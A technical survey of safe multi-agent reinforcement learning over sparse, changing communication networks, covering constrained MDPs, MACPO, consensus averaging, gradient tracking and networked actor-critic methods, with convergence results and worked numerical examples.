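# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning without a central coordinator: what is guaranteed over sparse and changing networks, and what is open

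## Learning under safety constraints, and what removing the coordinator changes

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A learner, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, for example robots carrying a load through a warehouse or controllers metering traffic into a city centre. In the cooperative case, they all work for a single shared reward.

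Reward alone is a poor specification for machines that can cause physical harm. A self-driving car rewarded for arriving quickly, for example, can earn more by running red lights. Safe reinforcement learning therefore measures harm separately from reward. The designer sets limits on one or more costs, and the agents have to maximise reward within those limits. For teams, most methods that do this rely on a coordinator, a computer that sees every agent's data while they learn. Many real teams have no coordinator, and each agent can communicate with only a few neighbours, over links that may come and go. It is far from obvious how much of the safety guarantee still holds under these conditions.

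### Putting a price on violations

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the prevailing framework of the field. A CMDP consists of states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving from one state to the next, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later steps count for less. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ earns an expected return $J$ and runs up an expected cost $J_c$:

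$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The task is to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the limit. With several costs there are several limits, and a policy that satisfies them all is feasible. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject established that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state, although that policy may have to randomise between actions to land exactly on the limit. If the transition probabilities are known and the states are few, a linear program finds it. Learners usually face neither condition, and so they turn to the Lagrangian:

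$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on cost. For any fixed price the problem turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

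where $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is 10, the multiplier stands at 0.5, the step size is 0.05, and recent runs cost 14 on average. The update gives $0.5+0.05\times(14-10)=0.7$. Now take two actions that differ only in their immediate effects, one with reward 3 and cost 4, the other with reward 0.6 and no cost. At the old price the risky action was worth $3-0.5\times4=1$ and won. At the new price it is worth 0.2 and loses. If the cost then drops to 8, the next update lowers the multiplier to 0.6, where the two actions tie, and a tie is exactly the situation in which an agent can mix them to meet the limit.

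For a single decision-maker in a finite CMDP, the right Lagrange multiplier leads to the constrained optimum. This can fail for teams whose members act independently, leaving a duality gap between the value the multiplier formulation gives and the value a feasible policy attains. Even for one agent, the update does not ensure that the constraint holds during learning. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that starting the multiplier too low allows violations, and starting it too high slows learning.

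### Which constraint, and whose

A limit on $J_c$ is a limit on an average. A policy that does no damage in 99 runs and 900 units of damage in the hundredth averages 9 units per run, so it satisfies a limit of 10.

Engineers often want a stricter constraint than a limit on expected cost. The torque in a robot arm, for example, has to stay below its maximum at every step, because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware, and any expected-cost limit above zero allows an occasional violation. A CMDP can still encode the strict requirement by making every violation lead to a heavily penalized failure state that the agent never leaves. Learning under such a requirement is hard, however, and according to Kushwaha and colleagues many algorithms leave per-step limits to external mechanisms like shields and barrier functions, which correct a dangerous action before it takes effect. A designer can also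 bound the probability of a violation, for example by requiring that a spacecraft crash on landing with probability at most $\delta$. A CMDP can encode this bound by assigning a cost of 1 on entry into a failure state that the craft never leaves, and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost then equals the probability of failure, though only approximately if costs are discounted, because a late crash counts for less than an early one.

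With several agents, a safety cost can depend on one agent or on several. Motor torque belongs to one robot, which can measure it and mostly control it, so the cost has the form $c_i(s,a_i)$. Fuel for a whole fleet is a sum, $\sum_i c_i(s,a_i)\le d$. Each vehicle can measure its own use, but the limit applies to the total. Other costs can't be split into one term per agent. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, describe three warehouse robots that push a large package towards a goal until it hits an obstacle. One robot should have pushed sideways, while the other two were right to keep pushing forward. If the training signal penalizes all three equally, their corrections conflict and the package stops moving. The cost of a collision between vehicles can't be split either, because it depends on the distance between them.

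The limits on fleet fuel and the package's clearance are coupled constraints, meaning that whether the team satisfies them depends on what several agents do. The torque limit is also partly coupled, because other agents can push a robot into a state where it needs more torque.

### MACPO, the method to beat

The main baseline for safe multi-agent learning is multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), which Gu, Kuba and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it as the first safe multi-agent algorithm that learns without a model of the environment. MACPO extends constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method. That method solves a small constrained problem at every update, so it does not have to wait for a Lagrange multiplier to converge.

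The agents play a cooperative game with one team reward $R(s,\mathbf a)$, where $s$ is the state and $\mathbf a$ is the joint action. They use a product policy, meaning that each agent draws its action independently of the others given the state. Agent $i$ has one or more costs of the form $C_i(s,a_i)$, each with a limit $d_i$. Other agents' actions do not enter $C_i$ directly, but they affect agent $i$'s later costs by changing the next state. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a car that crosses on red puts no other car in danger at that moment, but the traffic it causes may do so later.

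Agents that all improve their behaviour at once can break a safety limit even if each agent's change would be safe on its own. Suppose the safety cost is 8, the limit is 10, and three agents each find a more rewarding behaviour that adds 2 to the cost. Any one of them can switch safely, but if all three switch, the cost rises to 14.

MACPO avoids this by making the agents take turns. After the team has run its current joint policy and collected data, a shared estimator computes the advantage $A(s,\mathbf a)$, which is how much better a joint action does than the team's average behaviour in that state. The algorithm then draws a random order. The agent at the head of the order changes its policy to gain as much advantage as it can while the others keep their old policies; each later agent does the same, taking into account the new policies of those before it. An exact identity makes this work:

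$$A(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A_h(s,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1},a_h),$$

where $A_h$ is the extra advantage that agent $h$ contributes, given the actions of its predecessors. If every agent secures a gain on its own term, after subtracting a penalty for how far it has moved, the team's return cannot fall. The identity requires no assumption about how the team's value splits between agents.

Safety comes from a bound on how much a cost can rise when the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

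$$J_i(\bar\pi)\ \le\ J_i(\pi)+L_i(\bar\pi_i)+\nu_i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D(\pi_h,\bar\pi_h),\qquad \nu_i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_i^{C}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected cost, $A_i^C$ is the advantage computed for that cost, and $L_i$ is the predicted change from agent $i$'s own new policy. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, taken at the state where they differ most. The last term accounts for the worst-case harm to agent $i$ from all agents' policy changes. The agents update in turn, and each may change its policy only as far as this bound stays under the limit for every agent, so the smallest remaining slack among the agents limits the size of the next step. Gu and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the team's return never decreases between iterations and every cost limit holds at every iteration.

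The theorem is strong, but $\nu_i$ can be so large that it permits only tiny policy updates. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu_i$ is 39,600, so a slack of 2 allows the whole team a combined divergence of about 0.00005 per round. Steps that small are impractical for training a neural network, and nobody can check the divergence at every state of a large problem. The practical algorithm therefore replaces the worst state with an average over sampled states, fixes the step limit in advance, and approximates costs linearly. When an update is infeasible, it takes a step that only reduces cost. Zheng and colleagues note that, with sampling error and these approximations, the practical updates do not guarantee that every run satisfies the constraint. The proof also requires a feasible starting policy. The pseudocode permits an unsafe one, but only experiments support this.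 In the 2021 tests, where different agents controlled the body parts of simulated robots, MACPO began with unsafe policies and soon brought the costs close to zero.

More recent results are less favorable to MACPO. Zheng and colleagues ran it on the package task with one, two and three obstacles, and it never delivered the package in any of the three settings. With one obstacle, it avoided contact in 9.1% of episodes, compared with 10.4% for MAPPO, a common method that ignores the cost. On a second task, four agents had to pass through gaps while staying close enough to communicate. MACPO reached the goal without a violation 4.4% of the time, compared with 43.9% for SafeDiSTL, which divides each shared cost according to how strongly each agent's action influenced it. MACPO did better on a traffic task, where it learned to keep congestion down, but it let through only 47.6% as many trips as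 unconstrained MAPPO, while SafeDiSTL let through 71.4% as many.

These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method, who chose the tasks. They count an episode as safe only if no violation occurs, which is stricter than a limit on average cost. Even so, it is hard to attribute a success rate of zero to these choices alone. The package's position is part of the state, so a clearance cost technically fits MACPO's definition, but every robot then receives the same cost and cannot tell from it what to change. SafeDiSTL is better at assigning responsibility for violations to individual robots, but it still needs a coordinator because it trains with a central critic, a network that evaluates the team's behaviour from the full state.

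Gu and colleagues also proposed MAPPO-Lagrangian, a variant that uses multipliers and is simpler to run. At the start of each agent's turn, it resets that agent's multipliers to zero and then updates them over a few gradient steps (five in the original experiments), so their values don't carry over from one round to the next.

Taken together, MACPO in its exact or practical form draws on the following global information:

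- the full state and the joint action, from which the shared estimator computes the advantage (the finished policies can run on local observations);
- the team reward and every agent's recorded experience, in one common store;
- an agreed order of updating, and some way of knowing that one's turn has come;
- the ratio of new to old action probabilities for every agent that has already updated, because the algorithm multiplies the advantage estimate by this ratio before passing it on;
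- in the exact version, every other agent's current cost, limit and worst-case constant $\nu$, the predicted cost change of those that have already moved, and the amount of policy change the team has already used up;
- a joint policy to start from that satisfies everybody's limits.

A simulator provides all of this automatically, so it is easy to overlook. In the practical version, agents do not exchange slack. Each agent checks only its own cost and a fixed step limit, which saves communication but removes the term that protected the other agents.

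### From a coordinator to silence

MACPO uses centralised training with decentralised execution, the dominant approach in cooperative learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach formally. Each agent's policy $\pi_i(\cdot\mid o_i)$ depends only on its own observation $o_i$, while a critic $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ evaluates full states and joint actions during training and is then discarded.

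A team that acts without a central coordinator may still have needed one to learn. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the information agents have while they learn from the information they have when they act. For example, a drone that flies using its own camera may have learned in a simulator that pooled the cameras of the whole swarm. Without a separate training phase, agents have to learn while operating. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) adds that privacy may make central training infeasible even where someone could build the infrastructure. An older overview, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), observes that a central controller is generally missing except in fields with easy access to a simulator, such as video games and robotics.

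In federated learning, agents keep their raw experience and send only model parameters or updates to a server, which averages them and returns the result. The server receives less information than a coordinator does, but every agent must still be able to reach it.

Without a central server, agents can share information only through messages between neighbours. In the communication graph, each node is an agent, and an edge means that one agent can send messages to another. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) set up the model that much of the theory uses. In this model, the graph may change at every step, each agent chooses its own action and receives its own reward, and the team aims for the best average reward. The model also makes the strong assumption that every agent observes the global state. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under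 Constrained Communications* (2026) removes this assumption. Each agent sees only a local observation and approximates the global one from messages relayed over several links.

In the most decentralised setting, agents exchange no information. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which changes as they learn, so the usual convergence proofs no longer apply. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) says this approach avoids communication overhead but makes coordination harder and has no convergence guarantees. That is slightly too sweeping. The 2019 overview describes an algorithm for common-interest games that provably finds the team optimum using only states, local actions and rewards, and it notes that independent learning often performs acceptably in practice. Neither exception concerns safety limits. Allowing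 messages between neighbours made convergence proofs possible for a broader class of problems.

The 2018 paper uses "fully decentralized" for agents that communicate with their neighbours, while the 2026 paper on control uses it for agents that do not communicate at all. A guarantee that relies on communication between neighbours does not carry over to agents that have none.

### Who can talk and who can do harm

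A communication graph shows which agents can exchange messages, and it can differ from the graph of physical influence, which shows whose actions affect whose state, reward or cost. Two lorries on the same weak bridge affect each other's safety even without a radio link, while two drones in radio contact may be flying in different valleys and have no effect on each other. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the influence graph. It places a network on the agents' states, so that an agent can learn from information about neighbouring states alone.

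In the traffic task of Zheng and colleagues, the graphs can differ widely. Six outlying regions send vehicles through one central region, so each adds to the congestion there and affects the delays of all the others, even if its controller could communicate only with the region next door. In their navigation task, the graphs are linked because the cost measures whether the agents have drifted too far apart to stay connected. A move that takes them too far apart violates the safety constraint and also cuts off messages that might have helped to correct it.

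For a method that relies on neighbours, a missing edge in the communication graph mostly delays messages, as long as they can take another route. Leaving an influence edge out of the model is worse, because the agent then never learns that its actions are causing another agent's cost.

### The problem as it stands

In the April 2026 version of their survey, Kushwaha and colleagues list decentralised safe learning among five open problems. Safety limits often concern the joint state of several agents, and "no single agent can evaluate the global constraint alone." Limited communication bandwidth or range may keep an agent from finding out what the others are doing in time to react. The agents also learn simultaneously, so each agent's environment changes as it learns.

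Without a coordinator, the multiplier update is difficult because it needs a number from the whole team, $J_c(\pi)-d$. In the earlier example, the team cost was 14 against a limit of 10. Let that cost be the sum of three agents' costs of 3, 5 and 6. If each agent estimates the total by tripling its own cost, the estimates are 9, 15 and 18. Starting from 0.5 with the same step size as before, their multipliers move to 0.45, 0.75 and 0.9. The correct value is 0.7, so one agent has lowered its penalty on violations while the team is over its limit. However, the three multipliers average to 0.7, which is why consensus, or repeated averaging with neighbours, is the natural tool for costs that add up. Consensus helps much less in the example of the package that hits the obstacle, because the robots can all agree that a collision happened and still not know which of them should push differently.

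When agents learn simultaneously, even a correct total can be out of date. By the time the total of 14 has travelled across the network, the agents may have changed the policies that produced it, so they are setting penalties based on behaviour the team has abandoned. MACPO deals with this by having agents update in turn and keeping a shared record of the remaining slack, but someone has to manage both. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest borrowing from distributed constrained optimisation, a branch of control theory in which many parties meet a common limit without a central coordinator. Much of that theory was developed for static problems, a point the 2019 overview makes about consensus methods generally. In reinforcement learning, the constrained quantity depends on which states the system visits next, and every agent's update changes that.

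## Learning by averaging with neighbours

Consensus lets a network compute an average without collecting the data anywhere. Each agent starts with a number, sends it to its neighbours, and replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and theirs. Then it does the same again. If agent $i$ holds $x_i$, one round is

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Each agent averages its number with its neighbours' numbers, using weights from a table $W$ called the mixing matrix. The entry $W_{ij}$ is zero unless $i$ and $j$ are neighbours or the same agent. The number being averaged can be a cost, a reward, or one of the thousands of parameters in a learned model.

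### Which average the agents reach

Each row of $W$ has to sum to 1, so that agents who already agree keep their values. Each agent can ensure this on its own, but it is not enough to produce the right answer. Suppose the three agents from the previous section, whose costs of 3, 5 and 6 add up to 14, are on a line with the agent whose cost is 3 in the middle, so the two end agents can communicate only with it. If each agent gives equal weight to itself and to every neighbour, the end agents use weights of 1/2 and the middle agent uses weights of 1/3.

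The three agents converge to 4.43, but the true average is 4.67, because the middle agent's number has a total weight of 4/3 across the three averages and each end agent's number has only 5/6. Multiplying the agreed value by three gives a team cost of 13.3, while the true cost is 14.0. If the limit were 13.5, all three agents would wrongly agree that the team was within it.

The remedy is to make the columns sum to 1 as well. Column $j$ lists the weights that the agents put on agent $j$'s number, so the total after one round is

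$$\sum_i\sum_j W_{ij}x_j=\sum_j x_j\sum_i W_{ij}=\sum_j x_j .$$

A matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is doubly stochastic. Averaging with such a matrix keeps the total of the agents' values constant, so the only value they can all agree on is the plain average of their starting values.

An agent cannot set its own column, because other agents choose the weights in it. Symmetric weights avoid this problem, since a symmetric matrix whose rows sum to 1 also has columns that sum to 1. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* gives the Metropolis weights, which agents can compute from local information. Neighbours $i$ and $j$ give each other's values a weight of $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where $d$ is an agent's number of neighbours, and each agent gives its own value the remaining weight. On the line of three, both links get a weight of 1/3. Starting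 from 5, 3 and 6, one round gives 4.33, 4.67 and 5.00, the next gives 4.44, 4.67 and 4.89, and the total stays at 14. This method assumes two-way links, but push-sum can handle one-way links.

### How fast a ring agrees

In that example, from the first round on, the end agents' distance from the average shrinks by a third each round. The factor 2/3 is $\sigma$, the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$ in absolute value. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of averaging scales a given pattern of values. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all agents hold the same number. Every other pattern is a form of disagreement, and the one that belongs to $\sigma$ fades most slowly. With symmetric weights, the disagreement after $k$ rounds is at most $\sigma^k$ times the initial disagreement. The spectral gap is $1-\sigma$, so a small gap means slow consensus.

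A ring shows how small the gap can get. Let $n$ agents stand in a ring, each giving a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. The slowest disagreement is a single wave around the ring, in which agent $j$ holds $\cos(2\pi j/n)$. By a standard trigonometric identity, the values of an agent's two neighbours add up to $2\cos(2\pi/n)$ times its own value. One round therefore multiplies the whole wave by

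$$\sigma=\frac{1+2\cos(2\pi/n)}{3}.$$

On a ring of 10 agents, $\sigma$ is 0.873, and cutting the disagreement a hundredfold takes about 34 rounds. With 100 agents, $\sigma$ is 0.9987 and the same cut takes about 3,500 rounds. If all 100 agents could communicate directly and used weights of 1/100, one round would be enough. On a large ring, the gap $1-\sigma$ is roughly $13/n^2$, so ten times as many agents need about a hundred times as many rounds.

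Distance explains only part of the delay, since a message can cross a ring of 100 agents in 50 steps. If every agent forwarded every number it heard, labelled with its origin, all of them could compute the exact average after 50 rounds. But the messages would grow with the size of the team, which is manageable for a single cost figure and much less so for the parameters of 100 neural networks. Averaging with neighbours takes far more rounds, but it keeps the messages small and needs no list of members.

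### Gradient tracking

Agents often need to agree on the best value of something rather than on the average of fixed numbers. Let each agent have a private loss $f_i(x)$, and let the team look for the one $x$ that minimises the average loss. The obvious scheme is to average with the neighbours and then take a step down one's own gradient:

$$x_i\leftarrow\sum_j W_{ij}x_j-\alpha\nabla f_i(x_i).$$

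With a fixed step size $\alpha$, this method generally does not converge to the exact answer. Suppose two agents have losses $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\tfrac12(x-10)^2$, so the best compromise is 5, and both start there. Averaging leaves them at 5, but their own gradients are 5 and −5, so with $\alpha=0.1$ and equal weights they move to 4.5 and 5.5, and eventually settle at about 4.55 and 5.45. A shrinking step size would remove this error, but learning would become slower and slower.

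Gradient tracking gives each agent a second variable $y_i$, an estimate of the team's average gradient. It starts at the agent's own gradient, and the updates become

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j-\alpha y_i,\qquad y_i^{\text{new}}=\sum_j W_{ij}y_j+\nabla f_i(x_i^{\text{new}})-\nabla f_i(x_i).$$

With a doubly stochastic matrix, averaging preserves the total of the $y_i$, and the last two terms add exactly the change in the gradients, so the $y_i$ always add up to the sum of the current gradients. As the agents reach agreement, each $y_i$ approaches the team's average gradient, which is zero at the compromise. In the example, the agents first still step to 4.5 and 5.5 because the $y_i$ have not mixed yet. By the fifth step, both are within 0.01 of 5.

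Gradient tracking doubles the traffic, and the largest step size it tolerates depends on the spectral gap. In reinforcement learning, the gradients are also estimated from samples, so the $y_i$ track a noisy quantity. Gradient tracking is useful where the agents need a common $x$. Teammates can have different policies, such as when one robot pushes while another steers, but they do need a common estimate of how well the team is doing.

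### The networked actor-critic

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* bases its algorithms on that division. Each agent has an actor, its policy $\pi_i$ with parameters $\theta_i$, and a critic $Q(s,\mathbf a;\omega_i)$ with parameters $\omega_i$, which estimates the long-run value to the whole team of taking joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$. Agent $i$'s own reward is $r_i$, and $J$ is the long-run average of the team's mean reward.

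The team uses a product policy, so the logarithm of the joint policy splits into one term per agent. It follows that

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb E\big[A_i(s,\mathbf a)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big],$$

$$A_i(s,\mathbf a)=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{b}\pi_i(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b,\mathbf a_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The local advantage $A_i$ compares what happened with what agent $i$ could have expected had it drawn its action afresh while the others acted as they did. An agent can compute this gradient without knowing anyone else's policy, provided it has a good copy of the team's $Q$. The difficulty is that it observes only its own reward.

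At every time step the agents do the following:

1. They act and observe the new state and everybody's actions. Agent $i$ receives its reward $r_i$ and updates $\mu_i$, a running average of its own rewards.
2. Agent $i$ computes the temporal-difference error $\delta_i=r_i-\mu_i+Q(s',\mathbf a';\omega_i)-Q(s,\mathbf a;\omega_i)$, which is how far the critic's last prediction was from the reward plus its next prediction, and corrects its critic accordingly.
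3. It sends the corrected $\omega_i$ to its current neighbours and replaces it with the weighted average of what it holds and what it receives.
4. It moves its policy parameters $\theta_i$ along $A_i\nabla\log\pi_i$. The critic it uses for this is the one that came out of the previous round of averaging.

To see why local rewards are enough, suppose that three agents have identical critics and running averages of zero, that the two predictions in $\delta_i$ cancel, and that the rewards are 9, 0 and 0. The first agent corrects its critic as if the team had earned 9, and the other two make no correction. After a full round of averaging, every agent has a correction of 3, the team's mean reward. The averages are exact because the proof uses linear critics, which are weighted sums of fixed features, so averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their predictions.

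A second version of the algorithm uses a critic that evaluates only states. In this version, the agents also average their $\mu_i$ and a fitted model of the team's mean reward. They need this model because an actor that followed a temporal-difference error based on its own reward would pursue that reward at the team's expense.

The assumptions are strong. Every agent must observe the global state and also every other agent's action, because the critic evaluates joint actions. Rewards must be bounded. The ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's must approach zero, so that each critic nearly converges for the current policy before that policy changes much.

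The demands on the network are lighter than double stochasticity at every step. Rows must always sum to 1, but columns need to do so only on average over the random links. In addition, a single round must shrink the expected squared disagreement. Writing $C_t$ for the random mixing matrix at time $t$ and $N$ for the number of agents, the condition is that

$$\mathbb E\Big[C_t^\top\big(I-\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big)C_t\Big]$$

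has norm below 1; the matrix in round brackets extracts each agent's deviation from the average. Pairwise gossip, in which two randomly chosen neighbours average their values at each step, satisfies this whenever the graph of possible pairs is connected. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the assumption instead as a network that becomes connected over bounded intervals of time. That isn't the same condition. If half the links work on even steps and the other half on odd steps, the network may connect everyone every two steps without any single step reducing all forms of disagreement. The theorem does not cover such a timetable.

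Some of the standard technical conditions matter more for safety than for reward. Every policy must give every action a positive probability in every state, including the dangerous ones. The agents must also be able to get from any state to any other under every policy, which rules out a failure state that the team never leaves, the way a CMDP encodes a crash. Given the past, the state of the links must also be independent of the next reward. Random radio faults fit this condition well, but it is harder to defend in a task like the navigation problem of Zheng and colleagues, where the agents' positions determine both who can communicate and the team's reward.

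Under these assumptions, for fixed policies, all critics converge with probability 1 to the same parameters that a single learner with access to every reward would reach. The policies converge to equilibria of the averaged updates. If the critic's approximation error is small, such an equilibrium lies near a stationary point of $J$, where small changes to the policies bring no first-order improvement. The equilibrium need not be the best joint policy, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Single-agent actor-critic methods with linear critics had the same kind of guarantee at the time, so neither limitation is due to decentralisation.

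### How many samples and how many messages

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave a convergence rate in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They measure progress by the squared length of the policy gradient, which is zero at a stationary point. Their algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples but only $\varepsilon^{-1}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds of communication to bring the expected value of this measure down to $\varepsilon$. Ignoring the logarithm, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples and ten times as many rounds. The sample count matches the best known at the time for a centralised actor-critic.

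The algorithm saves communication by using batches. It makes about $1/\varepsilon$ policy updates. For each update, the agents collect batches of about $1/\varepsilon$ samples, then run about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds of averaging on their critics and rewards. Before sending a reward, an agent multiplies it by a random factor so that its neighbours don't learn the exact value, and the large batches average out this noise. These figures count communication rounds rather than bytes, and each reward message has to carry a whole batch.

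The network sits inside the constants. Averaging the rewards for $T'$ rounds leaves an error proportional to $\sigma^{2T'}$, and the theorem requires

$$T'\ \ge\ \frac{\ln M}{2\ln(1/\sigma)}$$

for $M$ agents. On the ring described above, that means at least 9 rounds per policy update for 10 agents and about 1,750 rounds for 100. A rate of $\varepsilon^{-1}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ looks the same in both cases.

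Chen and colleagues (2021) also compared two ways of learning the team's mean reward on a simulated ring of six agents. The fitted model from the second version of the networked actor-critic had an average relative error of more than 100%, while averaging the noisy rewards directly kept the error at or below about 0.01%. The test covered only one small problem with a linear model, and Chen and colleagues were evaluating their own method. Still, averaging measured costs is probably a better way to estimate a team's safety cost than fitting a model of them.

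Their paper's second algorithm comes with a guarantee of near-optimal return, not just convergence to a stationary point. It uses the natural gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. It gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable return using about $\varepsilon^{-3}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples, as long as $\varepsilon$ is not below what the approximation errors of the actor and critic allow. The proof needs further assumptions, including that the states and actions common under the optimal policy are not too rare under the policies the team tries during learning.

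Agents that learn while operating have to wait a long time between updates if they use large batches. Luo and Li (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, avoid this wait with an algorithm that updates the actor and the critic together after every sample, using step sizes of the same order. The sample count is still $\varepsilon^{-2}$ up to logarithmic factors. The agents can let up to about $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ updates pass between rounds of averaging without worsening this rate.

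Skipping rounds does increase disagreement, and the analysis shows by how much. Let $K_c$ be the number of updates between rounds and $\beta$ the critic's step size. Each update adds new disagreement in proportion to $\beta$, and the averaging removes it at a rate of $\sigma^{1/K_c}$ per update. The two balance when the disagreement is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{K_c\,\beta}{1-\sigma}.$$

At the same step size, a ring of 100 agents therefore sustains about a hundred times as much disagreement as a ring of 10, not counting another factor in the bound that grows with the number of agents.

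Both analyses assume a fixed, doubly stochastic mixing matrix, linear critics, and a global state that every agent observes. They establish convergence rates but don't cover the random, changing graphs that the 2018 theorem allows. Keeping actions private proved easier than handling such graphs. Luo and Li have a variant that, like the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, never shares actions, but it requires several rounds of averaging per update.

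### Neural networks in place of linear critics

Most practical systems use neural networks, for which none of these proofs hold. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025) adapts multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), a method that handles continuous actions and trains its critics centrally. In this version, besides the joint actions, which it still has to observe, each agent stores only its own observations and rewards. The critic's update also requires the actions the other agents would take next. Agents don't share policies, so each one learns "surrogate policies" that estimate its teammates' behaviour from its own observations.

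The agents then share critics during training in one of two ways. In the hard version, each agent replaces its critic's parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', as in the networked actor-critic. In the soft version, each agent adds to its critic's training loss a penalty that grows with the distance between its parameters and its neighbours'.

In the test task, 2 to 10 agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Original MADDPG scored best with two and three agents. With four and five, all methods reached about the same score, but MADDPG took longer. With 10 agents, both MADDPG and the hard version were unstable. Neither form of sharing beat the version in which the agents did not communicate. When the experimenters raised the total weight on other agents' critics from 0.001 to 0.05, the hard version became unstable with three agents and no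 longer converged with more.

This is weak evidence against averaging. All agents in this task receive the same reward and observe each other's relative positions, so a neighbour's critic has little to add. The networked actor-critic was designed for agents with different rewards. The averaging was also very weak. With 10 agents all linked and each placing a total weight of 0.001 on the others, the spectral gap is about 0.0011, smaller than that of the ring of 100. This may be why replacing the full network with a circle made almost no difference. The task was also too hard for the underlying method, since on inspection Bolliger and colleagues found effective behaviour only in teams of two and three.

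The instability of the hard version may reflect a general problem with averaging the parameters of neural networks. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters may then produce a network that computes something else entirely. Linear critics on shared features don't have this problem, which is a likely reason why overwriting worked in the theory and failed here, though the experiments do not isolate this cause.

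*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (January 2026) describes DG-MAPPO, a method in which agents estimate the global state by exchanging learned summaries of their observations. In each exchange, or hop, an agent combines its neighbours' summaries using attention, which gives more weight to the inputs it scores as relevant. After several hops, the agent feeds the result and its own raw observation into its own policy and critic.

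Agents use consensus only for the network that processes messages. After each training step, neighbours average its parameters, and an extra loss term penalises differences between their estimates of the global state. The averaging gives every member of a neighbourhood equal weight, as in the scheme that produced the wrong total on the line of three. This favours well-connected agents, which probably does little harm for message-processing parameters. But if agents with different rewards used these averaging weights to compute the team's average reward, the team would be optimising a different objective.

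The tests used combat scenarios from the game StarCraft II. In a scenario with 25 agents DG-MAPPO won 95.3% of games, against 100% for centrally trained MAPPO. In a harder one with 10 agents of different types it won 98.9%, against 81.8% for MAPPO. The MAPPO figures come from earlier publications and not from new runs, so small differences mean little. The experiments that vary the number of hops are more informative. With the communication range cut from 9 units to 4, win rates were as follows:

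| Scenario | Agents | 1 hop | Hops equal to half the team | Hops equal to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h vs 8z | 6 | 77.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

A single exchange with neighbours gives most of the benefit. A team of 10 doesn't need the 34 rounds from the ring calculation, because the agents need only enough information about distant teammates to act well, not an exact average. However, even at the shorter range, each agent was linked to about half the team on average, so these networks were far denser than a ring.

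DG-MAPPO's agents complete all the hops before every action, both during training and afterwards, so a team that uses 10 hops needs 10 exchanges per action. In ideal conditions, this creates more traffic than central training. It creates less when the data would have to travel over many links to reach a central computer. DG-MAPPO also requires a connected graph and a shared or averaged reward, and it has no convergence proof.

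### Average reward and the cost limit

None of these methods has a cost limit. The landmark task only deducts a fixed one point per collision, so if a collision lets the agents end up 1.5 units closer to their landmarks, colliding raises the team's reward. In the previous section's example, the risky action scored best with a penalty of 0.5 but not with 0.7. Agents that learned with a penalty of 0.5 could therefore converge on that action, with all their critics in agreement, even though it breaks the limit.

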